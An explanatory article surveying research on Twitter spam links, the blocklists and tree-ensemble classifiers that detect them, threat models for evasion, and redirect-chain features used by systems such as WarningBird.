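# Robust detection of spam links on Twitter and how spammers evade it

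## Spam links on Twitter and the classifiers that detect them

Spam links on Twitter lead to scams, malware, unwanted advertising or phishing pages, which imitate a login page to collect passwords. Thomas (2013), in *The Role of the Underground Economy in Social Network Spam and Abuse*, examined 25 million links from public posts and found that 8% of the distinct links led to spam. About 95% of those went to scams and 5% to malware or phishing. Oliver, Pajares and colleagues (2014), in *An in-depth analysis of abuse on Twitter*, gathered 573.5 million posts with links over two weeks in autumn 2013 and classed 5.8% of them as malicious, a share of posts rather than of distinct links. Both studies include only spam that the researchers' tools recognised, so the real share was probably higher.

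Most of the research on Twitter spam links was done before the site became X in 2023. The best-known measurements come from posts sent between 2010 and 2017, so the services and prices in them are from those years.

No staff could inspect millions of links a day by hand, so platforms and researchers use classifiers. These programs learn from labelled examples to sort new links into spam and harmless. But spammers can alter a post, an account or the servers behind a link until the classifier lets the link through.

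### From the post to the payoff

In 2017 the security company ZeroFox tracked a spam campaign of nearly 90,000 automated Twitter accounts, which it described in *Inside the Massive SIREN Social Network Spam Botnet*. Each account had a woman's name and a suggestive photograph, and together they sent more than 8.5 million posts. An account would quote a stranger's post and add a stock phrase with a link, or put the link in its own profile. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Porn Spam Botnet Has Evil Twitter Twin* (2017), about a fifth of the accounts were at least a year old when they first posted, because Twitter may treat new accounts with more suspicion.

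Clicking the link started a redirect chain, the series of addresses a browser passes through from the posted link (the initial URL) to the final page (the landing URL). The browser went first to t.co, Twitter's link shortener, then to goo.gl, Google's shortener, and then to a "rotator" site that checked what kind of program was visiting. If the visitor looked like an automated checker, the rotator sent it back to Twitter or Google, a trick called cloaking. Ordinary visitors went on to a subscription site for pornography, webcams or supposed dating. The intermediate addresses hid the destination and put a trusted name at the front of the link. They also let the spammer replace any address that a defender removed.

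The money came from the landing sites, which sold subscriptions. An affiliate programme, Dating Gold, paid outside marketers for each new member they delivered. The programme targeted men, which explains the photographs. A second scheme paid for sign-ups that included an email address and a phone number. ZeroFox's Zack Allen told KrebsOnSecurity that the people running the accounts were probably affiliates of this kind, not staff of the company behind the sites. The links drew more than 30 million clicks between February and June 2017. ZeroFox could count clicks because goo.gl published them, but it could not count sign-ups, so nobody outside the campaign knows what it earned.

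Other people also make money from the spam trade. Some merchants only register accounts in bulk and sell them, at around $20 per thousand according to SC Magazine's *Twitter accounts created to spread spam malware are easy to create*. Thomas tracked 27 such merchants for ten months and estimated their combined revenue at between $127,000 and $459,000. Certain link shorteners show advertisements around the destination page and share the income with whoever shortened the link, so a spammer can profit from a link to an ordinary news story. Some affiliate spam leads to a reputable shop, and the abuse is the unsolicited mass posting. Amazon, for example, paid up to 15% commission on purchases that followed a click, and Thomas found nearly 1.2 million spam posts leading there in seven months of data.

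Phishers instead gain control of more accounts. In a long-running scam that Oliver and colleagues examined, a hijacked account messaged its owner's friends with a shortened link. The link led through a chain of redirects to a page telling visitors that their session had timed out and that they should log in again. Anyone who did so gave the scammers another account whose friends had reason to trust it.

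### Why blocklists fall short

The simplest defence is a blocklist, a shared list of addresses known to be harmful. The most prominent is Google Safe Browsing, which major web browsers check before opening a page. A blocklist doesn't require a description of what spam looks like, and it rarely flags a harmless site, but it can't block a harmful address until someone has found and listed it.

Bell, Paterson and Cavallaro (2019), in *Catch Me (On Time) If You Can*, measured how long bad links posted on Twitter took to reach Google's blocklist, using more than 182 million posts with links from October and November 2017. In October they found 3,273 distinct links to deceptive pages, most of which took roughly 18 to 26 days to be listed. Seven domains accounted for 76% of the links. Most links from other domains were listed within six hours, so the long delays came mainly from the largest campaigns.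 Links from the seven domains appeared in 4,930 posts by accounts with a combined 131 million followers, though people who followed several of these accounts are counted more than once. The study excluded links that took more than a month to be listed.

A delay of weeks provides almost no protection. Thomas found that 80% of all clicks on 20,000 shortened spam links came within a day of the link's appearance on Twitter, and 90% within two days. This suggests that even a six-hour delay lets through many clicks.

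Shorteners cause a second problem, because a simple comparison finds no match when the list holds the landing page and the post holds a shortened address. Leaving delay aside, Thomas found that 39% of distinct malware and phishing links got past Twitter's check against Google's list this way, and those links made up over 98% of the malicious posts in his data. A checker can follow the redirects to the end, but spammers use cloaking to prevent this. Listing the shortener itself would block every legitimate link that uses it. Two other blocklists in his study had at some point listed whole services, such as the shortener ow.ly and the blogging site Tumblr, before removing them.

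Spammers also evade detection by using new addresses. Echeverria, Besel and Zhou (2017), in *Discovery of the Twitter Bursty Botnet*, found more than 500,000 automated accounts from early 2012, nearly all of which posted for about two minutes after they were created and never again. The accounts sent 2.8 million posts, and over 99.9% of the links were unique, so a list of exact addresses could have caught each of these links only after its single use. Yet of the 1.18 million links that used the shortener TinyURL, 99.9% led to just two destinations. Domains are nearly as disposable as short links. Chen and Subramanian (2018), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Detect Spam Campaigns that Use Botnets on Twitter*, looked up the twenty most-posted domains of one campaign and found that a single registrant had created all of them the day before it began. Other spammers in their data held many unused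 domains, apparently as spares.

Oliver and colleagues, however, concluded that blocklists do work when analysts combine them with other tools. They paired the blocklist of the security company Trend Micro, where two of them worked, with a search for groups of accounts that all posted links to the same set of domains. In one such group, 727 accounts each linked to all 11 of the same domains, a pattern that ordinary users would almost never produce. The combination caught 33 million malicious posts, but this figure doesn't measure how many the method missed or how many people clicked before the links were blocklisted. The search for groups also relied on patterns of behaviour rather than known addresses, which is closer to what a classifier does.

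### Accounts, posts and links

A detector can classify three different things, and research papers do not always distinguish between them. *Twitter Spam Detection* (Bazzaz Abkenar, Haghi Kashani and colleagues, 2020) reviews 55 papers and sorts them by what they analyse: the text, the user, the post, the network of connections, or a mixture.

Classifying an account as spam leads to its suspension, which stops everything the account does. This works poorly when the account belongs to a real person. Chen and Subramanian followed an app called twitbr that posted malicious links from the accounts of people who had signed up for it. When they checked, Twitter had suspended none of the twitbr accounts they had flagged, while it had suspended 96% of the accounts in a conventional campaign. They attributed the difference to the twitbr accounts belonging to legitimate users, who were probably unaware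 of what the app was doing.

Blocking a post removes one message, while blocking a link affects every post that carries it, whoever sent it. *PhishAri* (2013) detects phishing posts using evidence such as the length of the address, the number of redirects and whether the site sends automated visitors elsewhere. Monarch, a system in Thomas's dissertation, classifies links, visiting each one as users submit it and returning a verdict in real time. The levels mix in practice, since a link classifier may well use information about the post and the account.

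### Decision trees and tree ensembles

Those inputs, called features, are measured properties such as the length of the redirect chain, the number of countries the chain crosses, or the number of hashtags in the post. Each link becomes a row in a table, with one column per feature.

A decision tree classifies links through a series of comparisons. The first, at the root, compares one feature with a threshold, for example by checking whether the redirect chain is shorter than four addresses. Links that meet the condition go to the left branch and the others go to the right. Further comparisons can follow on either branch, and each path ends in a leaf, which holds the prediction.

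The training program chooses the comparisons. At each point it tries every feature with every possible threshold and keeps the split that separates spam from harmless links best. One common yardstick is Gini impurity. If a share p of the links in a group is spam, the impurity is

1 − p² − (1 − p)²

which is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture. Take ten invented links, five spam and five harmless, with an impurity of 0.5. Suppose a split on chain length puts all five harmless links and one spam link on the left, and the other four spam links on the right. The left group has an impurity of 0.28 and the right group 0. Weighted by size, the average is 0.17, a gain of 0.33. A split on hashtags that leaves three harmless and two spam links on one side, and the reverse on the other, brings the average down only to 0.48. The program picks chain length, then repeats the procedure inside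 each branch until further splits stop helping or the tree reaches a set depth.

A single deep decision tree tends to fit noise in its training data. Tree ensembles reduce this problem by combining many trees, and the two main designs are random forests and gradient boosted trees. A random forest trains each tree independently on a random sample of the links, considers only a random subset of features at each split, and averages the trees' results. Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and sums their outputs to get the final score.

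Security systems use both designs widely. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, list examples that include malware, phishing emails and online scams. Trees suit this kind of table because a threshold depends only on the order of the values, so kilometres, counts and percentages need no conversion to a common scale. Successive splits also pick up combinations, such as a long chain that crosses many countries. Monarch instead uses logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results.

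### Counting the errors

Two rates describe how well such a classifier works. The true positive rate is the share of spam links it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless links it flags. The classifier gives each link a score, and its operator chooses the cutoff above which a link counts as spam. Lowering the cutoff catches more spam but also flags more harmless links.

Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary boosted model of 30 trees on a public collection of Twitter links, then tested it on 71,070 harmless links and 55,732 spam links held back from training. It classified 99.38% of them correctly, with a false positive rate of 0.89%. These rates imply about 790 errors in all. The model wrongly flagged about 630 harmless links and missed roughly 150 spam links, for a true positive rate of about 99.7%.

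These numbers are excellent, but 44% of the test links were spam, a far larger share than on Twitter. A rough estimate of the difference this makes would apply the same two error rates to the 15 million links a day that Thomas gave as Twitter's load, assuming that 5.8% are spam, as in the 2013 count of posts.

| | Test set | One day on Twitter (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless links | 71,070 | 14,130,000 |
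| Harmless links flagged | about 630 | about 126,000 |
| Spam links | 55,732 | 870,000 |
| Spam links caught | about 55,580 | about 868,000 |
| Harmless share of all flagged links | about 1% | about 13% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. Harmless links far outnumber spam links on the platform, so a false positive rate below 1% still produces more than a hundred thousand mistakes a day, and about one flagged link in eight is harmless. Operators therefore care a lot about small changes in the false positive rate.

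### How one changed number gets a link through

Both columns also depend on the assumption that spammers don't change their behavior. They can violate it through evasion, which means changing a malicious input after the classifier is in place so that the classifier labels it harmless.

For example, a hypothetical decision tree might first check the length of a link's redirect chain and classify the link as harmless if the chain has fewer than four addresses. If the chain has four or more, the tree counts the hashtags in the post and classifies the link as spam if there are at least three.

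A spammer posts a link with a chain of five addresses and four hashtags. The link fails both checks, and the decision tree flags it. The spammer posts it again with two hashtags. The chain and the scam at its end are the same, but the tree now classifies the link as harmless. The change reduces the post's reach a little, since fewer people will find it through hashtags. Cutting the chain from five addresses to three would also have worked, but it would have removed some of the redirects that hide the landing page.

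An ensemble is harder to fool than a single tree, because one altered number may change the output of only a few trees and leave the total score above the cutoff. But each tree still responds only to which side of a threshold a value falls on, and some of those values are as easy to edit as a hashtag count. Test accuracy doesn't measure this weakness, because spammers posted the 55,732 test links before the model existed and so hadn't tried to evade it. A classifier is robust if its verdict would be hard or expensive to change even for a spammer who was trying to evade it.

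## Defining what the spammer wants, knows and can afford

How hard a classifier is to evade depends on the spammer's resources and knowledge. A spammer with one account and no money can change far less than one who runs thousands of accounts and rents servers, and a spammer who knows the classifier's thresholds can choose exactly the change needed to evade it. Measuring robustness therefore requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

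Spam became a standard subject for research on robust detection because spammers are real opponents who earn money when a message gets through and change their methods when messages are blocked. They also control part of the classifier's input. On Twitter, they choose the text, the account and most of the redirect chain, but they don't control Twitter's own link shortener or how other users respond.

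Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that spam data change in response to the classifier itself, so machine-learning methods that allow only for gradual drift aren't enough. Early email filters did well until spammers learned to insert harmless words and break up incriminating ones with punctuation. When engineers adjusted the filters, spammers found new tricks.

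### A game between spammer and filter

Dalvi and colleagues treated the problem as a game with two players. The spammer takes a message x and sends an altered version, A(x), on which the filter returns a verdict, C(A(x)). The spammer tries to maximise

Σ P(x, y) · [R(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

where y is the message's true class, P(x, y) is how often such a message occurs, R is the spammer's reward from the verdict, and W is the cost of the alterations, added up over all the features. Legitimate messages stay as they are. The filter's operator tries to maximise

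Σ P(x, y) · [S(C(A(x)), y) − Σ Vᵢ]

S is positive for a correct verdict and negative for a mistake, and it is more negative for blocking a legitimate message than for letting spam through. Vᵢ is the cost of measuring feature i. It is close to zero for the words of an email, but a platform that checks links incurs this cost each time it follows a redirect chain.

Given the first formula, the spammer's best move is to find the cheapest altered version that the filter would pass, and to send it only if it costs less than the extra reward for getting through. The spammer therefore gains nothing by editing an advertisement until it no longer sells anything.

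The operator can then adjust the filter to add up, for each incoming message, the probability of every spam message that the spammer would have turned into that message. A message that barely passes because of a few unusually innocent words becomes suspicious, since disguised spam would look like that.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Their filter was naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up the evidence from each word separately. The simulated spammer gained 20 units for each spam message that got through and lost 1 unit for each added word. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before tampering and all 481 after the spammer added words. The adjusted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408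 spam messages and the adjusted filter missed 164.

These results overstate how well the defence works, because the researchers gave the adjusted filter the spammer's exact costs and reward, while the simulated spammer planned against the old filter. In the word-adding version, the filter and the spammer never reached a stable outcome when they kept taking turns. Words that the spammer added became common in spam, so the filter stopped counting them as signs of a legitimate message and the spammer dropped them. The filter then began counting them as legitimate again, and the cycle repeated. Dritsoula et al. (2017) note that in many other security games the stable solution is for the defender to choose at random among several defences. The attacker then has no fixed rule to plan against.

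### Learning about a filter from the outside

Real spammers rarely know a filter's parameters. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, instead let their spammer experiment, by sending test messages to an account behind the filter and noting which ones arrive. This spammer doesn't need to reconstruct the whole filter, only to find one cheap message that passes. Lowd and Meek measured cheapness with a weighted linear cost:

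a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − bᵢ|

In this formula, b is the message that the spammer would most like to send, x is the message actually sent, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The product's name would have a high aᵢ, since removing it hurts sales more than removing most other words. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest value of a(x) among the messages that the filter passes. It is a natural measure of robustness, because a higher value means the spammer has to give up more.

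They trained two filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. In one set of trials, the spammer worked mainly with 1,000 common English words, and each added or disguised word counted as one change. Against naive Bayes, the messages found had a median of 34 changes and took a median of about 25,000 test messages to find. Against a maximum entropy model, a close relative of logistic regression, the medians were 12 changes and about 10,000 test messages. These medians exclude searches that failed at the start, which were 16% of all runs against naive Bayes and 28% against the maximum entropy model.

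Twitter accounts cost about $20 per thousand, so a spammer could afford many test posts. But thousands of nearly identical tests would also give Twitter a pattern to look for, a risk that Lowd and Meek's formula doesn't include.

### When the attack happens and what the attacker knows

Both of these models describe evasion. In poisoning, the spammer acts earlier and corrupts the examples from which the classifier learns. Spammers can do this because platforms need recent posts for training, and spammers write some of them. *A Survey of Attacks Against Twitter Spam Detectors in an Adversarial Environment* (Imam, 2019) describes tests of both attacks on a detector for Weibo, a Chinese counterpart of Twitter. Misleading examples inserted directly into the training data caused more errors than posts that imitated ordinary users. A classifier trained on corrupted examples may miss undisguised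 spam, so making spam harder to disguise doesn't solve this problem.

An attacker may know everything about a classifier or almost nothing. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's full structure and parameters. Chen and colleagues assume such an attacker when they test classifiers for Twitter links. Few spammers know this much, but Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give a reason to assume they do: a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret.

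A less informed attacker can submit any example and read the classifier's score, which shows whether a change brought the link closer to passing even if the verdict stayed the same. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) assume this access in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. Lowd and Meek's spammer learns only whether the filter blocked a message. A spammer who sends no tests and only watches which posts survive learns even less, and Lowd and Meek left open how much such a spammer can learn.

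Spammers on Twitter can see which of their links stay up. This signal is noisy because a post may also disappear when users report it or when Twitter suspends the account for another reason. Imam reports that in the Weibo tests, evasion did much more damage when attackers had full knowledge of the detector than when they had partial knowledge. A white-box test, which assumes full knowledge, therefore tends to overstate what a real spammer would achieve, which is safer than understating it.

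### Why a small distance is the wrong limit

Every threat model also needs a limit on how much the attacker can change, since anyone who can change everything can evade any classifier. The early spam research used costs for this. Kireev and colleagues recount that researchers largely abandoned costs after 2013, when image classifiers became the main subject and turned out to make mistakes after tiny changes to a picture. Image researchers usually limit the distance between the original and the altered input, often with the L-infinity norm:

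‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

The norm is the largest change to any single feature. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.03, the attacker may make every pixel up to 0.03 brighter or darker at once. This rule is sensible for pictures because all pixels are the same kind of quantity, brightening one is as easy as darkening it, and a small ε ensures that a person doesn't notice the changes.

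For spam links, a norm does not reflect how hard each change is for the attacker. Suppose an operator rescales two features to run from 0 to 1: the number of hashtags (0 to 20) and the account's age (0 to 10 years). With ε at 0.1, the attacker may add or remove two hashtags, or make the account a year older or younger. These changes are equal under the norm, but editing hashtags takes seconds, while getting an older account means waiting a year or buying one. Chen and colleagues point out that infrastructure changes also differ, since registering a new domain costs less than renting a new server.

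How hard a feature is to change also depends on the direction of the change. A spammer can get a younger account by registering a new one, but can't make an existing account older on demand. Chen and colleagues give an example from malware, where removing a digital signature from a program is much easier than adding one from Microsoft. Lowd and Meek's formula can weight each feature differently, but it uses the absolute value of each change, so an increase counts the same as a decrease of the same size.

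The third mismatch is that an altered picture has to look like the original, while nobody compares a spam link with the link the spammer would have preferred to post. Kireev and colleagues give the example of payment fraud, where a detector that withstands a change from $200 to $201 is of little use if the thief can get $2,000 past it. Large changes can still attract attention, for example when an account suddenly posts more than 99% of users do. A threat model can account for that risk without requiring every change to be small.

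The choice of limit affects which classifier looks best. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with four data points and two features. A dividing line designed to withstand equal changes in all directions classifies three of the four points correctly, with or without the attack it was designed for. Under a more realistic attack, in which one feature is easier to change than the other and easier to raise than to lower, it classifies only two correctly. A line designed for the realistic attack classifies all four correctly, with or without that attack.

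One remedy is a box constraint, which gives each feature its own limits:

xⱼ − lⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ xⱼ + hⱼ

Here the attacker may lower feature j by at most lⱼ and raise it by at most hⱼ. These limits can differ between features and between directions. But a box doesn't limit the total change across features, so an attacker who pushes twenty features to their limits counts the same as one who changes a single feature. Kireev and colleagues object that such limits can't represent the total cost of an attack.

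### Budgets and profits

A total cost can keep separate prices for the two directions:

c(x, x′) = Σ (pᵢ × increase in xᵢ + qᵢ × decrease in xᵢ)

Both Chen and colleagues and Kireev and colleagues use costs of this kind. The second group defines two attackers. The cost-bounded attacker looks for any x′ that the classifier passes, subject to

c(x, x′) ≤ ε

where ε is now a budget, in dollars for instance, and no longer a distance. The profit-seeking attacker also considers the gain g from a successful attack, and goes ahead only if

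g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

where τ is the smallest profit worth the trouble. If every disguise of a link would earn the same amount, the second condition becomes c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ. The profit-seeking attacker then behaves like a cost-bounded one with a separate budget for each link, larger for links that earn more.

In an invented example, a spammer expects to earn $50 from a link, but the classifier flags it. The cheapest disguise that would pass requires a new $35 server, a new $10 domain and removing two hashtags, which would lose $12 worth of clicks. The total is $57. A cost-bounded attacker with a $60 budget can afford this, so a test with that budget counts the link as a successful evasion. A profit-seeking attacker would lose $7, so they would not disguise the link.

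If three links share the new server and domain, each carries $15 of the shared costs and $12 of lost clicks, for a total of $27. The profit is $23 per link, enough even for a spammer who requires $20. A threat model that calculates the cost of each link separately can therefore overestimate the cost of evasion for a large campaign. But links that share a server form a pattern that a classifier can use, which limits how many links the spammer can spread the cost over.

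Kireev and colleagues used data on more than 3,400 human and automated Twitter accounts to compare an attacker with unlimited money to one who could spend no more than the attack would gain. They estimated the cost of changing features such as account age, likes and retweets from black-market prices, and used the number of followers as the gain. The attacker with unlimited money changed the verdict for 87% of the accounts that the classifiers had judged correctly, compared with 22% for the attacker with limited spending. The 22% figure is not a forecast of real spam, because setting one follower equal to one unit of money is arbitrary. Still, the difference suggests that a test that ignores profit can greatly overstate the danger.

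Assuming that the attacker has a fixed budget can also leave valuable targets with too little protection. On a dataset of home-loan applications, Kireev and colleagues found that training against a fixed-budget attacker sometimes raised the profit of a profit-seeking one. Training against a profit-seeking attacker improved robustness against both.

All of this depends on the spammer's costs, which the operator has to guess. A low estimate is safe, because a classifier that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. But preparing for a stronger attacker than the real one usually makes the classifier less accurate.

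### From the feature table to real posts and servers

So far the attacker has edited numbers in a table. A real spammer edits posts, accounts and servers, and the numbers change as a result. Pierazzi and colleagues call the table the feature space and the real objects the problem space. Let z be the real object, in this case a post together with the account, domains and servers behind it. The classifier receives only φ(z), the row of numbers x that describes it. An attack in feature space adds a change δ to the row. An attack in problem space applies a series of real edits T to the object, and the new row is

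φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

The last term, η, stands for side-effect features, changes that the attacker didn't seek but had to accept to keep the object real. Suppose a classifier would pass a link if its chain had three addresses instead of five and nothing else changed. Removing two addresses may also remove two domains, a server and a country from the chain, which changes several other features. These changes may help or hurt the spammer.

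Some rows don't correspond to any possible object. For example, a chain with only two servers can't cross four countries. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a table of phishing data that produces a page where 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites.

According to Pierazzi and colleagues, real edits must also meet four conditions. The attacker must be able to make them, the object must still work as intended, it must look plausible to a person, and the disguise must survive any automatic clean-up before classification. A link spammer can therefore alter only servers and accounts he controls. The link must still take people to the scam, the post must still look worth clicking, and the disguise must still work after the platform follows the redirects.

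Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack requires an attack in feature space, so if no permitted change to the row alters the verdict, no permitted change to the link will. A feature-space attack doesn't generally guarantee a real one, but it does if the attacker can produce every permitted row, as with a digital image in which each pixel can take any value.

Tests that alter the table are therefore more reliable when the classifier passes than when it fails. If the permitted changes include everything spammers can do, a classifier that withstands all of them also withstands real spammers. But an attack that succeeds on the table may be impossible to carry out in practice. Researchers still rely on these tests because they are much easier to run. For example, *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) tests network intrusion detectors by moving the numbers for an attack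 towards the average for harmless traffic, and acknowledges that a real attacker might not be able to produce traffic with those numbers.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested how often attacks on the feature table can be carried out on real sites. They took 11 real phishing sites that a neural network had detected, computed changes to each site's features to disguise it, and tried to rebuild the page and its address by hand to match. Their best methods worked for up to about 55% of the sites. Changing as few features as possible helped, since each extra change could conflict with another feature. Small changes to the address also kept the work manageable, whereas a drastic change might have required buying a new domain.

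The difficulty of making real edits doesn't protect a classifier for long if attackers can automate them. Pierazzi and colleagues showed this with Android malware by automatically transplanting code from harmless apps into malicious ones. They produced thousands of disguised apps, taking a few minutes each on average, and evaded both a leading detector and a version that other researchers had strengthened against evasion.

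## Building features from redirect chains, posts and accounts

Spammers can use software to edit thousands of posts for almost nothing, but they have to pay for every extra server. To save money, they send many links through the same few servers, which connects those links in ways that are rare among harmless ones. The strongest detectors take their features from these connections instead of judging each link on its own.

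### One site behind 6,585 accounts

Lee and Kim (2012), in *WARNINGBIRD*, followed links to a spam site named after black Ray-Ban sunglasses. In a 1% sample of public posts from 11 July 2011, they found that spammers had promoted the site through 6,585 different accounts and shortened links. Those posts made up about 2.8% of all sampled posts with links. A detector that examined accounts or short links one at a time would have found almost no repeats.

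But the redirect chains converged. Each short link led to one of several small redirect sites, then to a site that supposedly offered free videos, and from there to the sunglasses site. A program on that site checked whether the visitor was using a normal browser. If so, it sent the visitor through one more redirector to a random spam page, and if not, to Google.

Another campaign from the same month, which posed as a news site, had no such check. Its six domain names made it harder to block, but the spammers reused the same servers for all six, so the domains shared the same IP addresses.

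### What cloaking hides and what it leaves visible

Cloaking is possible because each request gives the server information about the visitor before it responds. A browser sends its name and version, and the IP address may show that the visit comes from a security company. ZeroFox found that the rotator in the 2017 botnet turned away requests from cURL, a common tool for downloading pages without a browser. A spammer can also put the redirect in JavaScript, which browsers run but simple crawlers (programs that visit pages automatically) don't. More advanced crawlers run it too, but the spammer can still require a mouse movement or show the harmful page only at certain times.

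Spammers also use visitors' locations. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024), a study of sites that advertise illegal goods and services through search engines, describes one site that redirected visitors from China to illegal material. Many sites in the study also had very long redirect chains. Google follows at most five redirects per visit, so a chain of six or more may escape its checks even without cloaking.

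If cloaking succeeds, the crawler records a harmless landing page, and a classifier that analyses this page has the wrong data. The initial URL is also unreliable, since spammers can create new short links at will. But the crawler must follow the same first redirects as other visitors before it reaches the server that checks for crawlers, and it records each address on the way. Lee and Kim therefore look for the entry point, the address shared by the most redirect chains. It usually appears in the crawler's record even if every later address is a decoy.

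A spammer could avoid this by giving each link its own redirector and running the check there, before the chains meet. This would cost more than sharing redirectors because it would require many more servers.

### Three links through one redirector

An invented example shows how a detector turns these connections into numbers. Three posts contain three different links, A1, B1 and C1, and a crawler records these chains:

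- A1 → A2 → R → L1
- B1 → R → L1
- C1 → C2 → R → L2

Chain length is the number of addresses in a chain, so the three lengths are 4, 3 and 4. All three chains pass through R, which puts them in one connected component. Its distinct addresses are A1, A2, B1, C1, C2, R, L1 and L2, so its size is 8.

R is the entry point because it appears in three chains, while L1 appears in two and every other address in one. An address's in-degree is the number of different addresses that redirect directly to it. A2, B1 and C2 redirect directly to R, so its in-degree is 3. Two chains end at L1, but both reach it from R, so its in-degree is 1.

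A high in-degree doesn't prove that a link is spam. Hundreds of readers may create short links to the same news story, which gives the story's address a high in-degree. But the story is at the end of those chains, whereas R is in the middle and redirects visitors to two different pages. Chain length is also ambiguous because advertising networks use redirects heavily to choose an advertisement for each visitor, according to *Shady Paths*, a study of redirects on the web. A classifier therefore needs several of these features together.

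Now suppose R cloaks by redirecting all three of the crawler's visits to Google's home page. The home page replaces L1 and L2 in the record, so the component shrinks from eight addresses to seven and the number of landing pages falls from two to one. The three chain lengths and the in-degree of R stay the same.

R and Google's home page now each appear in three chains. Lee and Kim break such ties by choosing the address nearest the start of the chain, which is R. They also exclude the 1,000 most visited websites, well-known shorteners and some other domains that they checked by hand. Without this exclusion, if unrelated campaigns used Google's home page as a decoy, it could become the most frequent address in each of those campaigns' chains.

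### From posts to WarningBird's verdict

Lee and Kim's WarningBird collects 10,000 posts with links, follows the redirects and looks up each server's IP address. It counts domains that share an IP address as one, which exposes campaigns like the one with six domain names. Over 16 days, WarningBird flagged an average of 335 different entry points a day with this grouping and 80 without it.

The system then finds the entry point of each chain and computes twelve features. Five describe the redirects: the chain's length, how often the entry point appears among the 10,000 posts, its position in the chain, how many different initial URLs are connected to it, and how many different landing URLs are.

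The other seven features compare the posts and accounts that share an entry point. Three are the number of accounts, the number of different apps that sent the posts, and the similarity of the texts. The other four measure how much the accounts vary in creation date, followers, friends (the accounts they follow), and the ratio of followers to friends. A spammer who registers a thousand accounts in one week and inflates their followers with the same software may give each account a believable profile, but the accounts will be unusually alike.

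Lee and Kim ranked the features by how well each one alone separated spam from harmless links. Chain length came first, followed by the number of apps and the spread of creation dates. The number of accounts came last, and text similarity was also weak. Many spammers hadn't varied their wording to disguise a campaign, though Lee and Kim had expected them to.

Lee and Kim used Twitter's account suspensions to label their training data, because many of the spam links, including those to the sunglasses site, weren't on any public blocklist. If Twitter had suspended the accounts behind an entry point by 11 August 2011, they labelled the entry point as spam, and otherwise as harmless. This gave them 41,721 spam and 183,113 harmless entry points from two months of posts. They compared seven versions of simple linear classifiers on this data and chose a logistic regression.

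They tested the classifier on posts from the month before the training period and the month after. For the later month, they reported 93.11% accuracy, with 3.67% false positives and 3.21% false negatives (missed spam). Both error figures are shares of all the links tested, and most of those links were harmless, so the classifier missed far more than 3.21% of the spam. The last three rows below are converted from the published figures.

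| | Month before training | Month after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless entry points | 71,220 | 91,888 |
| Spam entry points | 6,730 | 4,421 |
| Accuracy | 91.10% | 93.11% |
| Accuracy if every link is called harmless | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| True positive rate | about 12% | about 30% |
| False positive rate | about 1.4% | about 3.8% |

By these labels, WarningBird missed most of the spam in both months, and classifying every link as harmless would have been slightly more accurate. The labels partly explain these poor results, because Twitter hadn't yet suspended every spam account and some of the apparent false positives were probably spam.

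A later check supports this. Between 1 September and 22 October 2011, Lee and Kim sampled 14,905 accounts that WarningBird had flagged, and by 28 October Twitter had suspended 9,250 of them. The researchers examined 500 of the remaining accounts by hand and judged 320 to be suspicious. If those 500 are typical of the rest, about 86% of the flagged accounts were spammers. In the July–August test, only about 27% of the flagged entry points had a spam label. Accounts and entry points are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that WarningBird's warnings were much more accurate than the test implied. The check did not measure how much spam the system missed.

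WarningBird's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it wrongly treats a page with a JavaScript redirect as the end of the chain. The system also took about 28 milliseconds to process each link, including 24 milliseconds to follow redirects. At that rate, it could process 127,000 links an hour, while Twitter users were posting roughly a million.

*Shady Paths* objects that spammers can easily change the profile features that WarningBird partly relies on. Lee and Kim concede that features from posts and accounts are easier to fake than those from redirects, but argue that faking them still takes time and resources.

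### Three families of features, and a fourth

In *A Domain-Agnostic Approach to Spam-URL Detection via Redirects*, Kwon, Baig and Akoglu (2017) relied more heavily on infrastructure. Earlier detectors often used the words of a post, which predict spam well but are easy to change. Kwon and colleagues looked for features that a spammer would need money or management effort to change, drawing them from each redirect chain and the whole connected component around it. These features fall into three families that correspond to how spammers operate.

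Shared-resource features measure the reuse of servers and redirectors. Heterogeneity features measure how varied a chain's infrastructure is. Spammers often use hijacked computers or bulletproof hosting (servers rented from providers that ignore abuse complaints). They take these machines wherever they can get them, so a chain may cross several continents, while harmless chains usually stay within one or two countries. Flexibility features measure how easily a spammer can adapt, for example by using many initial URLs to make posts look different, or several domains so that a campaign can continue if one is lost.

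Chen and colleagues later extracted 25 features from the same data for their work on robust classifiers. They dropped some features that nearly duplicated others, such as a maximum where the original set also had an average. Their list includes a fourth family of features, which describes the post and the account.

| Family | Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resources | Entry-point in-degree | Addresses that redirect straight to the entry point |
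| | Average in-degree | The same count, averaged over all addresses in the chain |
| | Chain weight | How often each redirect in the chain occurs in the data, added up |
| | Component size | Addresses in the connected component |
| | Component density | Redirects in the component, relative to the number possible |
| | Shortest chain | Length of the shortest chain in the component |
| | Domains per landing server | Average number of domains on the IP addresses of the component's landing pages |
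| | Domains per server | Average number of domains on the IP addresses in the chain |
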